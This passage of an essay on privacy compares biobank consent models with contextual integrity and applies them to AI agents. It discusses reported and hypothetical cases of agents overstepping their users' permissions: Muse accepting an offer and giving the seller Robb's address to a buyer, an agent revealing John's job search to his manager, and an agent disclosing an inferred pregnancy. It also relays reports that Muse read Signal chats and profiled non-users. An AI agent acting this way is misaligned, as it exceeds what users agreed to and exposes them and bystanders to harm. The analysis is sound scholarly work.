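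Oversight is meant to deal with those exceptions. Grady and colleagues suggest writing limits into the consent, based on surveys of what a given population finds objectionable. An oversight body would then check that each study respects those limits and doesn't conflict with donors' values. To keep the cost down, they propose a two-step process that involves existing review boards only in certain cases. This would protect donors' convictions better than a review that looks only at scientific quality and data security. But it depends on surveying the right population, since a national survey would probably have missed the Havasupai's objection to migration research.

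For communication, the group had in mind a website where donors could follow the research, comment on it and opt out. A 1990s breast cancer trial shows what communication can add. The trial included more than 13,000 women and found that tamoxifen made invasive breast cancer less common in those at high risk. The investigators later wanted to test the stored DNA for mutations in BRCA1 and BRCA2, which are linked to the disease. The women had consented to future genetic research in general, but not explicitly to this test. According to another set of NIH slides, the investigators told them about the new study and let them opt out and withdraw their DNA. The investigators also anonymised the samples and did not give the women their individual results.

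The original consent arguably covered the test already. But the notice let each woman object while her sample could still be removed, since nobody can find a particular woman's sample once it is truly anonymous. Anonymity also meant that a woman with a dangerous mutation would not learn of it from the study.

The workshop left for further research what kinds of studies donors would want to exclude, what they want to know when they consent, and how to put the model into practice, including in other countries. The phrase "wherever feasible" also makes communication the weakest part of the model, since a biobank short of money can easily decide that a website isn't feasible.

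### What the rules require

The revised Common Rule made broad consent a formal option in American research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019), it can replace ordinary informed consent only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information and specimens. The consent must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect it to permit the studies later conducted. It must also state what material researchers may use, whether they may share it, what kinds of institution may receive it, and how long they may keep it, which can be indefinitely. If researchers will not tell donors about particular studies, they must say so and warn donors that they might have refused some of those studies.

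Nobody can list every conceivable study, and *Understanding Broad Consent* does not recommend trying. But it recommends erring on the side of disclosure where research might raise sensitive moral, religious or cultural issues, such as research with embryonic stem cells.

When researchers later want to use the material, a review board must find, in a limited review, that the study falls within the scope of the consent and that the privacy protections are adequate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*. *Genomics, Big Data, and Broad Consent* explains that if someone refuses broad consent, a board cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable material.

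Making refusals binding has also given at least one institution a reason not to ask for broad consent. Researchers who never ask can still apply for a waiver or remove the identifiers, while those who ask must keep track of every refusal for as long as the material exists. University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* explains that the university's review board does not plan to offer the option because it requires a sophisticated tracking system and the other routes remain open.

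International guidance requires more supervision. The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Taipei on Ethical Considerations regarding Health Databases and Biobanks* (2016) treats consent to "multiple and indefinite uses" as valid only if donors have been adequately informed about matters including the risks, the rules of access, any commercial use and how the biobank is governed. Donors must also be told that they may be unable to withdraw if the biobank makes their material non-identifiable. An independent ethics committee must approve uses of the material, check whether the original consent covers them, and have the right to monitor the work. Donors may ask how a biobank has used their data, and may change or withdraw their consent at any time without reprisal, though this affects only future use.

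When a biobank explains its governance, as required, it tells donors the terms on which it holds their samples. Few people can judge a governance plan, but donors have grounds to complain if the biobank quietly changes those terms. The declaration also requires biobanks to plan for a change of ownership or closure. However, it is addressed mainly to physicians and allows democratic legislatures to adopt other procedures under strict data protection rules. According to *A blank check or a global public good?*, a study of ethics committee members in Colombia, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences also requires appropriate governance, and sharing must not harm participants' rights and welfare.

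The Declaration of Taipei has become more important since 2024, when the World Medical Association (WMA) revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its main statement on medical research. As Espí (2025) notes in *Ethics in Data-driven Research*, the revised Helsinki text refers to the Declaration of Taipei for the first time, on the secondary use of data and samples. The WMA is now revising the Declaration of Taipei too, and the role of consent is under discussion. The programme of the WMA's *Fourth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration* (2026), held in September, included sessions on how Nordic countries justify their extensive use of health data and on ethical safeguards beyond consent.

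### Other ways of asking

Some ethicists would rather let donors make more decisions than add oversight to a single consent. In dynamic consent, a personalised digital interface connects donors with researchers (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014, *Dynamic consent*). On *‘CTRL’*, a platform for genomic research, participants can choose between detailed options, change their choices over time and say which results they want to receive. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) suggests that such systems may also help recruitment and reduce costs such as postage.

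Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta consent, which lets people decide in advance how researchers should ask for their consent. Someone might give blanket consent to publicly funded national research on her non-genetic data, require a new request for research on her genome, and refuse commercial use. Ploug and Holm tried out the idea in Denmark with a smartphone app (*Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, 2017). In *Meta consent* (2015), they doubt ordinary broad consent partly because patients often give it during a medical appointment, when both patient and doctor are thinking about the illness. The same doubt applies to Robb, who gave his standing permission while he was trying to sell a keyboard.

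The procedures differ mainly in who decides when researchers propose a new study:

| Procedure | What the donor settles at the start | What happens when researchers propose a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | The first study only | The biobank asks again |
| Broad consent | A bounded range of research and how the biobank governs it | A committee decides whether the study falls within the range |
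| Tiered consent | Which categories of research to allow | The biobank decides which category the study belongs to |
| Dynamic consent | Preferences that the donor can keep changing | The biobank follows the current preferences, or asks through the interface |
| Meta consent | How the biobank should ask about each category | The biobank asks only the donors who wanted a request |

Manson thinks biobanks may offer meta consent, which lets donors choose the type of consent they give, but have no duty to. Manson's main practical objection in *The biobank consent debate* (2018) is the burden it creates. If 30,000 donors have chosen to receive a new request for each study, software can contact them instantly, but each sample remains unusable until its donor replies. Even if most donors choose broad consent, the biobank has to maintain the system because any of them may change their mind, and it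 must avoid bothering those who asked not to be contacted. Manson compares the proposal to settling a debate about taxation by letting everyone pick their own tax system, since rules for biobanks have to balance donors' preferences against the public's interest in research.

Manson admits he has no reliable figures, and allows that meta consent might help recruitment and public trust. Ploug and Holm reply (2019, also titled *The biobank consent debate*) that his treatment of costs is incomplete and that his analogy misconstrues how biobanks conduct research. Manson seems right that a biobank wrongs nobody by making an honest offer on fixed terms. But most of his argument depends on flexibility being expensive, so it is weaker where a system can already record detailed choices and reach its users.

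A record of a donor's detailed choices can still fail to reflect what she wants. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a donor who allows cancer research on the assumption that it will never involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in some cancer research. The biobank has recorded her choice but not her assumption, so it uses her sample in a study she would have refused. Other categories are unclear from the start. A donor may want to allow public research and refuse private research, but much research in public institutions now involves private partners.

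### Whether broad consent expires

Ploug and Holm also argue that broad consent expires. Research methods, purposes, types of data and governance change, and they think that consent given under the old conditions eventually stops authorising what researchers do under the new ones. Manson uses this argument against them in *The case against meta-consent* (2020). Meta consent includes broad consent among its options, so if broad consents expire, the biobank will have to ask donors who chose that option for consent again too. Meta consent would then be much like dynamic consent, but arguably even more costly. Ploug and Holm reply in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020) that the problem is real and that a national consent platform would solve it without the costs Manson fears.

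A national platform would make it easier to ask donors again, but somebody would still have to decide when to ask. That is difficult partly because "expiry" covers several different events. A consent does not seem to expire just because it is old. Under Dougherty's principle, a permission still counts if the person who gave it has not revoked it, and a donor who has followed and approved of a biobank's work for thirty years has no reason to object if it relies on her original consent.

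A new method may fall outside the scope of the original consent. Suppose a donor agreed in 1990 to tests on a few genes, and researchers now want to read her whole genome and link it to her medical records. She never permitted that, so no permission for it could expire. A change of governance is more like the failure of a condition, in Chadha's sense. If she agreed only on condition that a public hospital ran the biobank, and a company then buys it, her permission no longer holds. If she has instead come to disapprove of research she once supported, her consent stands until she withdraws it, but she may have forgotten giving it.

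*Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* treats stable aims and governance as core conditions of a broad consent. These conditions fit this analysis better than a fixed period of validity would. Participants may disagree about which changes matter, and the interviews in *A qualitative study of participants’ views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* suggest that no simple formula can predict what will worry people. The study recommends testing a mixed system in which donors choose categories at the start and an oversight body, with participants involved, decides when a change calls for new consent.

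### A broad consent that is also deep

Mikkelsen and colleagues judge all these procedures by three criteria. Donors should learn about the relevant risks, be able to assess whether the research fits their values, and have a real opportunity to reconsider for as long as they take part. They think ordinary broad consent informs donors well, because the main risk to them is a leak or misuse of their data. That risk depends mostly on how the biobank is run, and the biobank can explain this at the start. They think broad consent does worse on values and on the chance to reconsider.

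Mikkelsen and colleagues propose making broad consent "deep" by adding two safeguards. First, before each study, reviewers would decide whether it falls within the scope of the donors' consent, separately from whether it is otherwise ethical. The consent would have to name the values that guide decisions about research and any areas it excludes. Second, the biobank would report to its donors regularly, for example once a year, on recent results and newly approved studies. Donors could ignore the reports, so Mikkelsen and colleagues expect them to be less tiring than repeated requests for consent.

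Unlike in Grady's model, communication here is compulsory. The consent form would state that the consent is valid only if the biobank keeps sending the reports. On a strict reading, a biobank that stops reporting loses every donor's permission at once, which gives it a much stronger incentive to keep reporting than a promise to communicate where feasible.

Mikkelsen and colleagues' claim that this protects donors best is less secure. They admit that only specific consent gives donors more protection against studies that offend their values, and they reject it partly because it is expensive and tiring. They also object that a relative in the room may pressure people who consent online. But a doctor who hopes a donor will agree can't pressure her in person when she is at home, and a donor who decides to leave after reading the yearly report will probably do that at home too. Their argument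 is strongest for a large biobank whose studies carry similar risks.

### What would do the same work for an agent

An agent's disclosures vary much more than a biobank's studies do. Even if a company runs its servers perfectly, its agent can cause serious harm by sending one message to the wrong person. Users therefore need more protection for each disclosure than donors need for each study, and research safeguards have to be adapted before they can be used for agents.

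Independent review is the hardest of these limits to reproduce for an AI agent. A committee can take weeks to review a study, but a buyer on Marketplace expects an answer within minutes. The committee also doesn't need to know whose samples the researchers will use, whereas people reviewing Muse's messages would have to read them, which would itself be a disclosure. Software can check messages as they go out, as Meta's Sentinel does, but then the company is reviewing its own agent by its own rules. Meta also reviewed Robb's complaint itself and reported on its own privacy controls. Mikkelsen and colleagues want reviewers to ask, as a separate question, whether the use fell within what the person agreed to, and a company with a product to defend has a conflict of interest in answering that.

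An outside body could still review an agent's permissions in advance, much as an ethics committee must approve a biobank before it opens. It could check what "Allow Always" lets an agent send, and would probably have asked why permission to answer messages also let the agent disclose a home address. It could also inspect complaints afterwards, if the users agreed. But it could not stop the agent from misjudging a particular buyer.

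Limiting a permission to one purpose is easier. Permission to sell one keyboard can end when the keyboard is sold, after which the agent can't rely on it to give out the address. But Muse sent the address while selling the keyboard, so that limit would not have helped Robb. He needed the permission to state why the address would be shared, just as the cancer donor needed a record of what she assumed. "Give my address to a buyer once I have agreed to a pickup" includes that reason and excludes Usman.

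Withdrawal protects donors because the biobank still has their samples and can keep them out of future studies, though it can't undo finished ones. Withdrawing an agent's permission can only prevent further disclosures, and it failed to do so in the test with Robb's five friends. For an instruction such as "stop giving out my address" to work, it would have to change the standing permission and any saved reply that contains the address, no matter where the user types the instruction. The women in the breast cancer trial could withdraw before the new test took place. An agent could offer something similar by holding a sensitive message for a few minutes so that the user can cancel it, though this helps only users who are looking at their phones.

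Renewal should depend mainly on changes to the agent and its access. Robb's permission was at most a few weeks old, so a yearly renewal would have made no difference to him. Ploug and Holm's list of changes applies quite closely to agents. An update may let an agent negotiate when it could previously only answer questions, the user may connect a new kind of data, or another company may take over the service. Connecting a health app to an agent that can write through three channels would create three new routes for disclosure, and the old permissions to send messages would cover all of them unless the software prompted the user again. The user's life also changes, for example when a friend in hiding moves in. Renewals tied to the agent and its access would miss such changes, so a time limit is useful as a backstop.

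Notice of use is the easiest safeguard to copy, since an agent can easily keep a record of what it told to whom. The record should come from the messages actually sent, not the agent's own account, and it should list sensitive facts and their recipients so that users don't have to read every conversation. A donor who learns of an objectionable study from a yearly report can usually still keep her sample out of the next one. Robb learned of Usman's visit late the same night, which was quick compared with a biobank's notice but too late to keep his address private. A record like this would still let him warn anyone who lived with him, since Muse would not have notified them.

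## When an information flow is appropriate, with or without consent

Anyone who shared Robb's flat had an interest in who learned the address, regardless of what Robb had agreed to. Theories of consent have little to offer such a person because they start from whoever gave permission. The theory of contextual integrity, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, starts from how the information moves. On this theory, whether a flow of information preserves people's privacy depends on whether it follows the norms of its social context.

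In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum used the theory to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places. Older theories struggled with this because people in the street have already let passers-by see them. Drawing on Michael Walzer, a political philosopher who divides social life into spheres with different standards of justice, she argued that each context has norms about what information people may gather there and how they may pass it on. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argued that people care most that information about them flows appropriately, and that the right to privacy is neither a right to control that information nor a right to keep it from others.

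### Describing a flow and judging it

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, restates the theory with five parameters. A description of a flow is incomplete until it specifies all of them:

1. the sender, who passes the information on;
2. the recipient, who gets it;
3. the data subject, whom it is about;
4. the type of information, such as a symptom, a grade or a salary;
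5. the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality, a legal requirement, payment or consent.

When a patient describes a rash to her doctor, she is both the sender and the data subject, the doctor is the recipient, the type of information is a symptom, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. Whether a flow is appropriate depends partly on the roles in which people act. If the doctor is also her cousin, he still may not mention the rash at a family lunch, because he learned of it as her doctor.

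A context such as healthcare, education or employment consists of roles and activities, and the purposes and values they serve. It isn't a place, so two surgeons discussing a house sale in a hospital corridor are not exchanging medical information. A context's norms may be written or unwritten, and they can come from law, custom or professional ethics, so an investigator can look for them in several places. American rules on health and financial records, for example, specify all five parameters. Surveys can vary one parameter at a time and record how people's judgements change. People also tend to be surprised or angry when a norm is breached, as when a good friend tells others about one's troubled marriage.

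Nissenbaum presumes that a flow that breaks an established norm is wrong, but because many new flows are beneficial, she then compares the new practice with the old one on three counts: the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and how well each practice serves the purposes of the context. The third is peculiar to her theory. Suppose employers want medical records so that they can hire healthy people. If patients fear that their employers will see the records, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, which will harm their own health and other people's. The flow therefore defeats the purpose of healthcare, whether the employers or the patients have more at stake.

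*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure from the 2010 book, where it is called the augmented decision heuristic. The procedure doesn't always favour the data subject. A doctor who reports an infectious disease to public health officials may be acting against the patient's wishes, but the report helps prevent others from falling ill, which is also a purpose of healthcare.

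### Consent as one condition among many

In this scheme, consent is one of the possible transmission principles. In some contexts the norm requires the data subject's agreement, while in others that agreement is irrelevant. For example, tax authorities require people to report their income, and an American judge may issue a search warrant if the police show probable cause. Sometimes the norm requires consent from somebody else, such as a child's parent. Nissenbaum cites a health-privacy rule under which patients may see their own psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist approves.

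An information flow can therefore be appropriate without the subject's consent. For example, an agent may give an ambulance crew the address of a user who has collapsed, and a doctor may report a patient's infectious disease.

An information flow can also be inappropriate with consent. Suppose an employer asks staff to send in photographs of their marked ballots, and one employee is happy to do so. Her consent may be valid and cover exactly this act. But the secret ballot exists so that nobody can reward or punish people for how they vote, and if willing employees send photographs, the employer can draw conclusions about those who don't. Her consent can release the employer from a duty to her, but the practice still undermines the secret ballot for everyone else.

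If contexts already have norms, many of the disclosures an agent makes need no special permission. If consent alone made disclosures permissible, a user would have to foresee each kind of disclosure or grant a blanket permission. A user who asks an agent to book a dentist's appointment does not need to authorise it to send her name, because dentists ordinarily get their patients' names. Nor does she need to forbid it from telling the dentist about her divorce.

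### The trouble with notices

Most websites and apps rely on what privacy scholars call notice and consent. The company describes its practices, the user agrees, and the company treats them as acceptable. Nissenbaum calls this approach procedural because it allows any practice as long as the company has followed these steps.

Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer policies, which people often propose as a remedy, won't overcome a "fundamental flaw", the assumption that individuals can understand every relevant fact when they make a bargain with a company. A notice that sets out every recipient, condition and exception is too long for people to read or understand, while one short enough to read leaves out details that could change their minds. Better writing can ease this conflict, which Nissenbaum calls the transparency paradox, but can't remove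 it.

The paradox is worse for an agent than for a website. The user with eight permissions opened fifteen routes from a source of information to a channel for sending it. Suppose each route can lead to ten kinds of recipient, such as a manager, a relative or a buyer, and carry ten kinds of fact. A complete notice would then have 1,500 entries. A short one might read, "The agent may use information from your accounts when it replies for you." That is true and easy to understand, but hardly anyone reading it would think of their manager learning that they are looking for another job.

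Nissenbaum would back the notice with substantive norms for each context, limiting what data a company may collect, whom it may share the data with and under what conditions. The notice could then be short without misleading anyone, since it would only have to mention departures from what people already expect. A household can sensibly sign a removal firm's contract unread for much the same reason. But somebody would have to write down and enforce these norms, which is much harder than redesigning a prompt.

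### A seller's address

The theory is easiest to apply to a flow that almost nobody would object to. A seller and a buyer have agreed on a price and a pickup time for a keyboard, and the seller sends his street address so the buyer can collect it. The seller is both the sender and the data subject, the recipient is a confirmed buyer, and the type of information is an address. The transmission principle is that the seller shares the address after they have agreed to meet, and for that meeting only. Each row below changes only one of these five parameters.

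| Parameter | Changed to | Is the flow still appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | An earlier buyer, who still has the address | No, because he received it for his own visit |
| Recipient | Anyone who asks whether the keyboard is available | No, because most enquirers never buy |
| Data subject | A friend who is hiding at the flat | No, unless the friend agrees |
| Type of information | The address and the hours when the flat is empty | No, because the buyer needs only the address |
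| Transmission principle | The buyer may pass the address on to others | No, because the seller loses any say over who comes |

The verdicts on the recipient and the transmission principle also follow from the purpose of a second-hand market, which is to let strangers trade. If asking "Is this available?" were enough to get a seller's address, some people would stop selling from home and others would give false addresses, which would leave buyers worse off too.

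Some readers may disagree with a row, particularly if they live where sellers routinely print their address in the advertisement. They have a different norm in mind, and the table shows which parameter they disagree about. By contrast, "The agent shared an address" specifies only the type of information and, in part, the sender, so two people can argue over it while imagining different recipients.

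Usman looked like a confirmed buyer because his offer had been accepted, but only Muse had accepted it. Whether he was a confirmed buyer or only an enquirer depends on whether Muse could accept the offer on Robb's behalf. Contextual integrity doesn't settle that, because it is a question about the scope of Robb's permission, but it explains why the answer matters so much.

### An email to the manager

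The other example comes from research on agents' privacy failures. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, recount a case that Shao and colleagues constructed. An agent drafts a reply to the manager of its user, John. It looks in John's calendar and mentions in the draft that he is "talking to a few companies about switching jobs".

John is the data subject and, since the agent writes in his name, he also appears to be the sender. The recipient is his manager, and the type of information is his plan to leave. No familiar transmission principle fits, because the manager has no right to know at this stage, John has not decided to tell him, and John made the entry for his own use. The norm at most workplaces is that employees may look for other jobs discreetly and tell their manager when they resign.

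If the recipient were a recruiter, the same sentence would be unremarkable. If the agent had told the manager only that John was busy at three o'clock, it would have disclosed his availability, a type of information colleagues commonly share. If the calendar entry concerned a colleague's job search, the disclosure would be worse, because John's own wishes could not justify it. If John had told the agent to mention the other companies because he wanted a raise, the message would be a normal negotiating tactic. The sender matters too. A prospective employer who called the manager for a reference without John's agreement would do him the same harm as the agent did.

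The manager arguably has a legitimate interest in knowing, since he may have to find a replacement, but employment contracts usually protect that interest with a notice period, which gives him time to plan once the decision is firm. If he learned of every exploratory conversation, he might pass John over for a promotion or a project, and employees who feared this would be slower to move to jobs that suited them better. So comparing the purposes supports the custom of discretion fairly well.

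Timing matters in both examples. A disclosure to the manager that is improper today can be proper next month, and an enquirer can properly receive the address ten minutes later, once the seller has accepted an offer. The flow can become proper even though the sender, recipient, subject and type of information stay the same. A standing permission that distinguishes only between kinds of action, such as sending an email or answering a Marketplace message, cannot account for this change.

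John may well have given the agent broad access to his calendar and permission to answer his email. On the evidential account of consent, the norms of his workplace are a large part of the evidence for what those permissions cover. A general instruction to answer email therefore leaves the ordinary norms of email in place. This means contextual integrity can help to interpret the permissions someone has given, as well as to judge information flows that nobody has given permission for.

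### Facts that the user never supplied

John had typed his plans into a calendar, but an agent can also work out facts that its user never entered anywhere. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which new data are derived from data lower down. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest remarks at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first person to confess to him. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest is the murderer, although neither man said so.

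Companies infer sensitive information from purchases. In the best-known case, the American retailer Target analysed what customers bought to identify those who were pregnant. Customers could accept that a shop knew what they had bought and still be shocked that it knew they were pregnant. The usual defence is that a company may draw any conclusions it likes from purchase records it legitimately holds. By that reasoning, the loose norms for information about vitamin and toiletry purchases would also apply to information about pregnancy.

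Nissenbaum rejects that defence, but she doesn't claim that every vitamin purchase deserves the protection of a medical record. In her view, how someone reached a conclusion doesn't determine who may have it. A sound inference shows only that the new information is probably true. One still has to describe the resulting flow by its five parameters, with pregnancy as the type of information, and judge whether it is appropriate.

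So an agent's permission to read a source is weak evidence that it may pass on what the source implies. Suppose a user connects her calendar and pharmacy emails so that an agent can arrange her week. The agent declines a wine tasting for her and tells the host that she isn't drinking because she is pregnant, which she has told nobody. She agreed to let the agent read the emails and answer invitations, and it did only those two things. But news of her pregnancy is hers to give, so on Manson's account the agent had permission to share it only if she intended to permit that, under that description or a similar one. She could hardly have intended it if she had no idea that the agent would infer the pregnancy.

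Some sensitive inferences start from information that doesn't look personal. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. In one of their examples, an agent keeps suggesting a run and learns something about the user's physical condition from the refusals. In another, an agent often has to read messages aloud, which suggests that the user's sight is poor. Deliveries that a pet-care assistant schedules may reveal when the house is empty. In this last case, the agent may disclose nothing sensitive itself, and the recipient draws the conclusion.

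These examples are also difficult for contextual integrity. Nissenbaum admits that the theory has trouble with what she calls data primitives, such as a single mouse click or a location reading, because norms apply to information that means something to people. For example, people have no norm about refusing to go for a run. She thinks theories based on consent do no better, because a person who agrees to hand over data without knowing what the data mean is picking rather than choosing.

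People do seem to have views about inferences once somebody describes them. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a survey of 598 people by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, who varied what an AI system had inferred, how far in the future the inference applied and who received it. Respondents found it more appropriate to share outputs about the present or near future than about the distant future, especially when the outputs concerned identity or major life events. None of the five parameters directly captures this difference. One could treat a prediction as a different type of information from a present fact, but that may stretch the category.

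### Other people's information

The theory lists the data subject separately from the sender, which matters when an agent handles information about someone other than its user. On Manson's account, people can permit only what they have the power to permit, so a user's permission, however broad, can't waive duties owed to a friend. It may remove the user's own grounds for complaint, but not the friend's.

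The standard example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data through a personality-quiz app. The people who installed the app had given some form of consent, although few would have guessed where their answers would go. But the app also collected data about their Facebook friends, and most of the people whose data the consultancy received had never installed it. Facebook's rules at the time let apps gather such data unless the friends had changed a setting, which is a very weak form of advance consent. The users who installed the app could not consent for their friends.

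Nissenbaum points out that people were outraged by the recipient, a firm that wanted to manipulate voters, as well as by the missing consent. Even if every friend had consented, the flow would have moved information meant for friends, such as holiday photographs, into a political campaign and damaged the democratic process.

An agent with access to its user's messages is in a similar position to the app. Every conversation in an inbox includes at least one other person, who may have written about their own health or somebody else's. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, relays a Reuters report that, according to internal posts at Meta, Muse had read Signal chats and posted bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. Booth (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, found from Muse's internal instructions that it maps its users' contacts, including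 people who don't use it, and shares anonymised insights across its system. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that these non-users have no way to opt out.

An agent doesn't need consent from everyone it mentions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book dinner for six, and one guest has written that she is allergic to nuts. The agent tells the restaurant without asking her. The information is medical and she hasn't agreed to share it, but she would probably be annoyed if the restaurant didn't know. Telling the restaurant serves the purpose for which she mentioned the allergy. Now suppose another guest has confided that he is recovering from alcoholism, and the agent asks the restaurant to keep the wine list away from him. This also concerns a guest's health and seems helpful, but he told a friend in confidence and didn't choose to tell the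 restaurant's staff.

Whether an agent may read a message is less clear than whether it may pass one on. A person who writes to a busy executive knows that an assistant may open the letter, and many people would accept software that summarises a friend's inbox, including their own messages. They might not accept it if the company that runs the software also kept a profile of them. Under the theory, the message then has two recipients, the friend and the company, but the sender addressed it only to the friend. Jenkins and colleagues report that the experts at the Valencia workshop left open whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders. The restaurant case suggests that everyday disclosures may need nobody's consent, provided that the agent respects the terms on which the bystander shared the information.

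### What chatbot users find acceptable

If recipients and purposes matter as much as the theory implies, people's judgements should change when the recipient or purpose changes. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, AIES 2025) tested this by showing 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody shared the user's ChatGPT conversations. Each scenario combined seven randomly chosen details: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had been asked or informed, whether the data were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them, both on 100-point scales.

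The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference. Participants judged a hospital much as they judged an insurance company or a big technology firm, and research into AI's risks much as they judged personalised advertising. What did matter was how the sharing took place:

| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −4.2 | +2.4 |
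| User informed, instead of asked for consent in advance | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Data not anonymised | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |

These effects are small. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6, well below the middle of the scale, and asking for consent did not bring it close. Asking people in advance raised ratings no more than telling them did. Participants seem to have minded not knowing about the sharing more than not having a say in it. The wording may partly explain this, because the scenarios stated that someone had asked for the user's consent but not that the user had given it.

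Tran and colleagues conclude that users care more about procedural safeguards than about who receives the data. Taken at face value, this would count against Nissenbaum. The estimated differences between a hospital and any other recipient are close enough to zero that a difference of more than about four points is unlikely, so imprecise measurement alone doesn't explain the result.

But the theory predicts that a hospital may receive conversations about health in order to treat someone, not that hospitals are acceptable recipients in general. Because the researchers drew the details at random, many scenarios paired a hospital with personalised advertising or with fighting terrorism. The analysis averaged these with more sensible combinations, which could hide a strong effect in the sensible ones. Tran and colleagues recognise that their method can't isolate more complex flows. All the recipients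 were also institutions that the user had no dealings with, so the study didn't compare a friend with a manager, which is the sort of difference that decides the job-search case.

Studies with more familiar recipients do find that the recipient matters. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe work on connected heart monitors in which participants distinguished clearly between doctors, relatives, manufacturers and insurers. High-school students in another study were most comfortable with parents seeing their educational data and much less comfortable with peers seeing it. The chatbot study probably shows that people distrust the bulk sharing of their conversations with almost any institution. It provides little evidence about whether an agent may mention one fact to one acquaintance.

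Its participants also rated their willingness to give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personalised answers, and the average was 16.6 out of 100. People who connect their inbox to an agent may be unusual, or they may have misgivings but do it to get a task done. Either way, connecting an inbox doesn't mean they have stopped caring where its contents go.

### Whether agents have norms yet

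Outright opposition to contextual integrity has been rare. *The danger of contextual integrity* reports that some scientists who discuss the theory understand it better than others, but that none dissent from it. AI agents have made the disagreements sharper. Jenkins and colleagues report that some participants in the Valencia workshop thought researchers should discard the theory, because there is not yet a space with well-defined norms for agents' information flows. Others thought the underlying idea was sound and only its application had to change.

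The sceptics' case is strongest for information flows that had no counterpart before AI agents. In one of the workshop's examples, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant while trying to book a table, fails to get a reservation and tries another restaurant. The first restaurant keeps the address even though the user has no booking there. A person making the calls would seldom give an address before knowing that a table was available. There is even less custom to go by when agents pass information to other agents, or store it for months and combine it with something new.

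But many of an agent's disclosures end with a person in a familiar role. The norms for what a manager may learn about an employee's job search are the same whether the employee or some software typed the email. The novelty lies mainly in the earlier steps, from the user's accounts to the agent and from the agent to the company that runs it. Where no earlier practice offers a comparison for these steps, Nissenbaum would map the flow and judge it directly by interests, values and the purposes of the context. The address left with the first restaurant clearly fails this test, since it served no purpose once the booking had failed. The method gives less certain answers when people disagree about the purpose, as they may over an agent's long-term memory.

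Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report a recurring worry at the PrivaCI symposium, a meeting on contextual integrity at the University of Illinois in June 2026, that the word "agent" obscures who is acting and whose interests the system serves. Contextual integrity requires a sender but has no rule for identifying one. If Muse is Robb's instrument, he sent his address to Usman. If Muse counts as part of Meta, he sent his address to Meta and Meta sent it to Usman, and each of those flows needs its own justification.

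### Custom and the people who make it

A theory that starts from established norms may protect bad ones. Nissenbaum accepts that her approach is conservative, and anticipates the criticism that practices often become established because they suit the powerful. In one of her own examples, people don't usually ask their colleagues what they earn. That reticence can help an employer underpay some of them. She answers that an established norm is only presumed appropriate. Someone who judges pay secrecy by its effects on fairness and on the purposes of employment may well reject it.

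This answer is adequate for old norms but weaker for new ones that a company helps to create. At the symposium, Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University described "context gaming", in which organisations shape what users expect so that a questionable flow comes to look normal. If agents gave out sellers' addresses for five years, sellers would come to expect it and would say so in surveys. People may also say they accept a flow because they have no alternative, as when students say they are comfortable with software that their school requires. Participants at the symposium also asked whether, while norms are still forming, the theory describes them or prescribes what they should be.

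Apthorpe proposes pairing contextual integrity with data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that personal data should be limited to what a purpose requires. The combination works well for the seller's address, because an agent wouldn't need to send it before anyone had agreed to a pickup, even if people had become used to agents doing so. Under minimisation alone, a company can define its purpose so broadly that almost any disclosure becomes necessary, and ordinary users' expectations are a useful check on that.

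Another speaker, Sophia Wushanley of the University of Michigan, questioned whether appropriate flow is the same as privacy. She thinks privacy often means stopping information from flowing, and that societies are sometimes right to sacrifice it for other goods. The two views usually lead to the same decision. If an agent gives an unconscious user's address to an ambulance crew, Nissenbaum would say the user lost no privacy, while Wushanley would say the loss was well worth it. Wushanley's view makes it easier to explain why the user might still want to know afterwards what the agent told the crew.

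### People who want something different

Zhang and colleagues object that methods based on social norms overlook how much privacy preferences vary. Some people tell everyone at work that they are job-hunting, and some sellers would willingly put their address in the listing. An agent that enforced the average person's norms on them would annoy them and override a choice that is theirs to make.

Contextual integrity can accommodate most of these people, because many norms make the subject's consent a condition. The custom of keeping a job search quiet protects the employee, so the employee can set it aside. One person's consent isn't enough to set aside a norm that also protects others. A therapist's agent isn't entitled to post about a patient's recovery, even if the therapist is unusually open, and the cheerful employee still can't send in her ballot.

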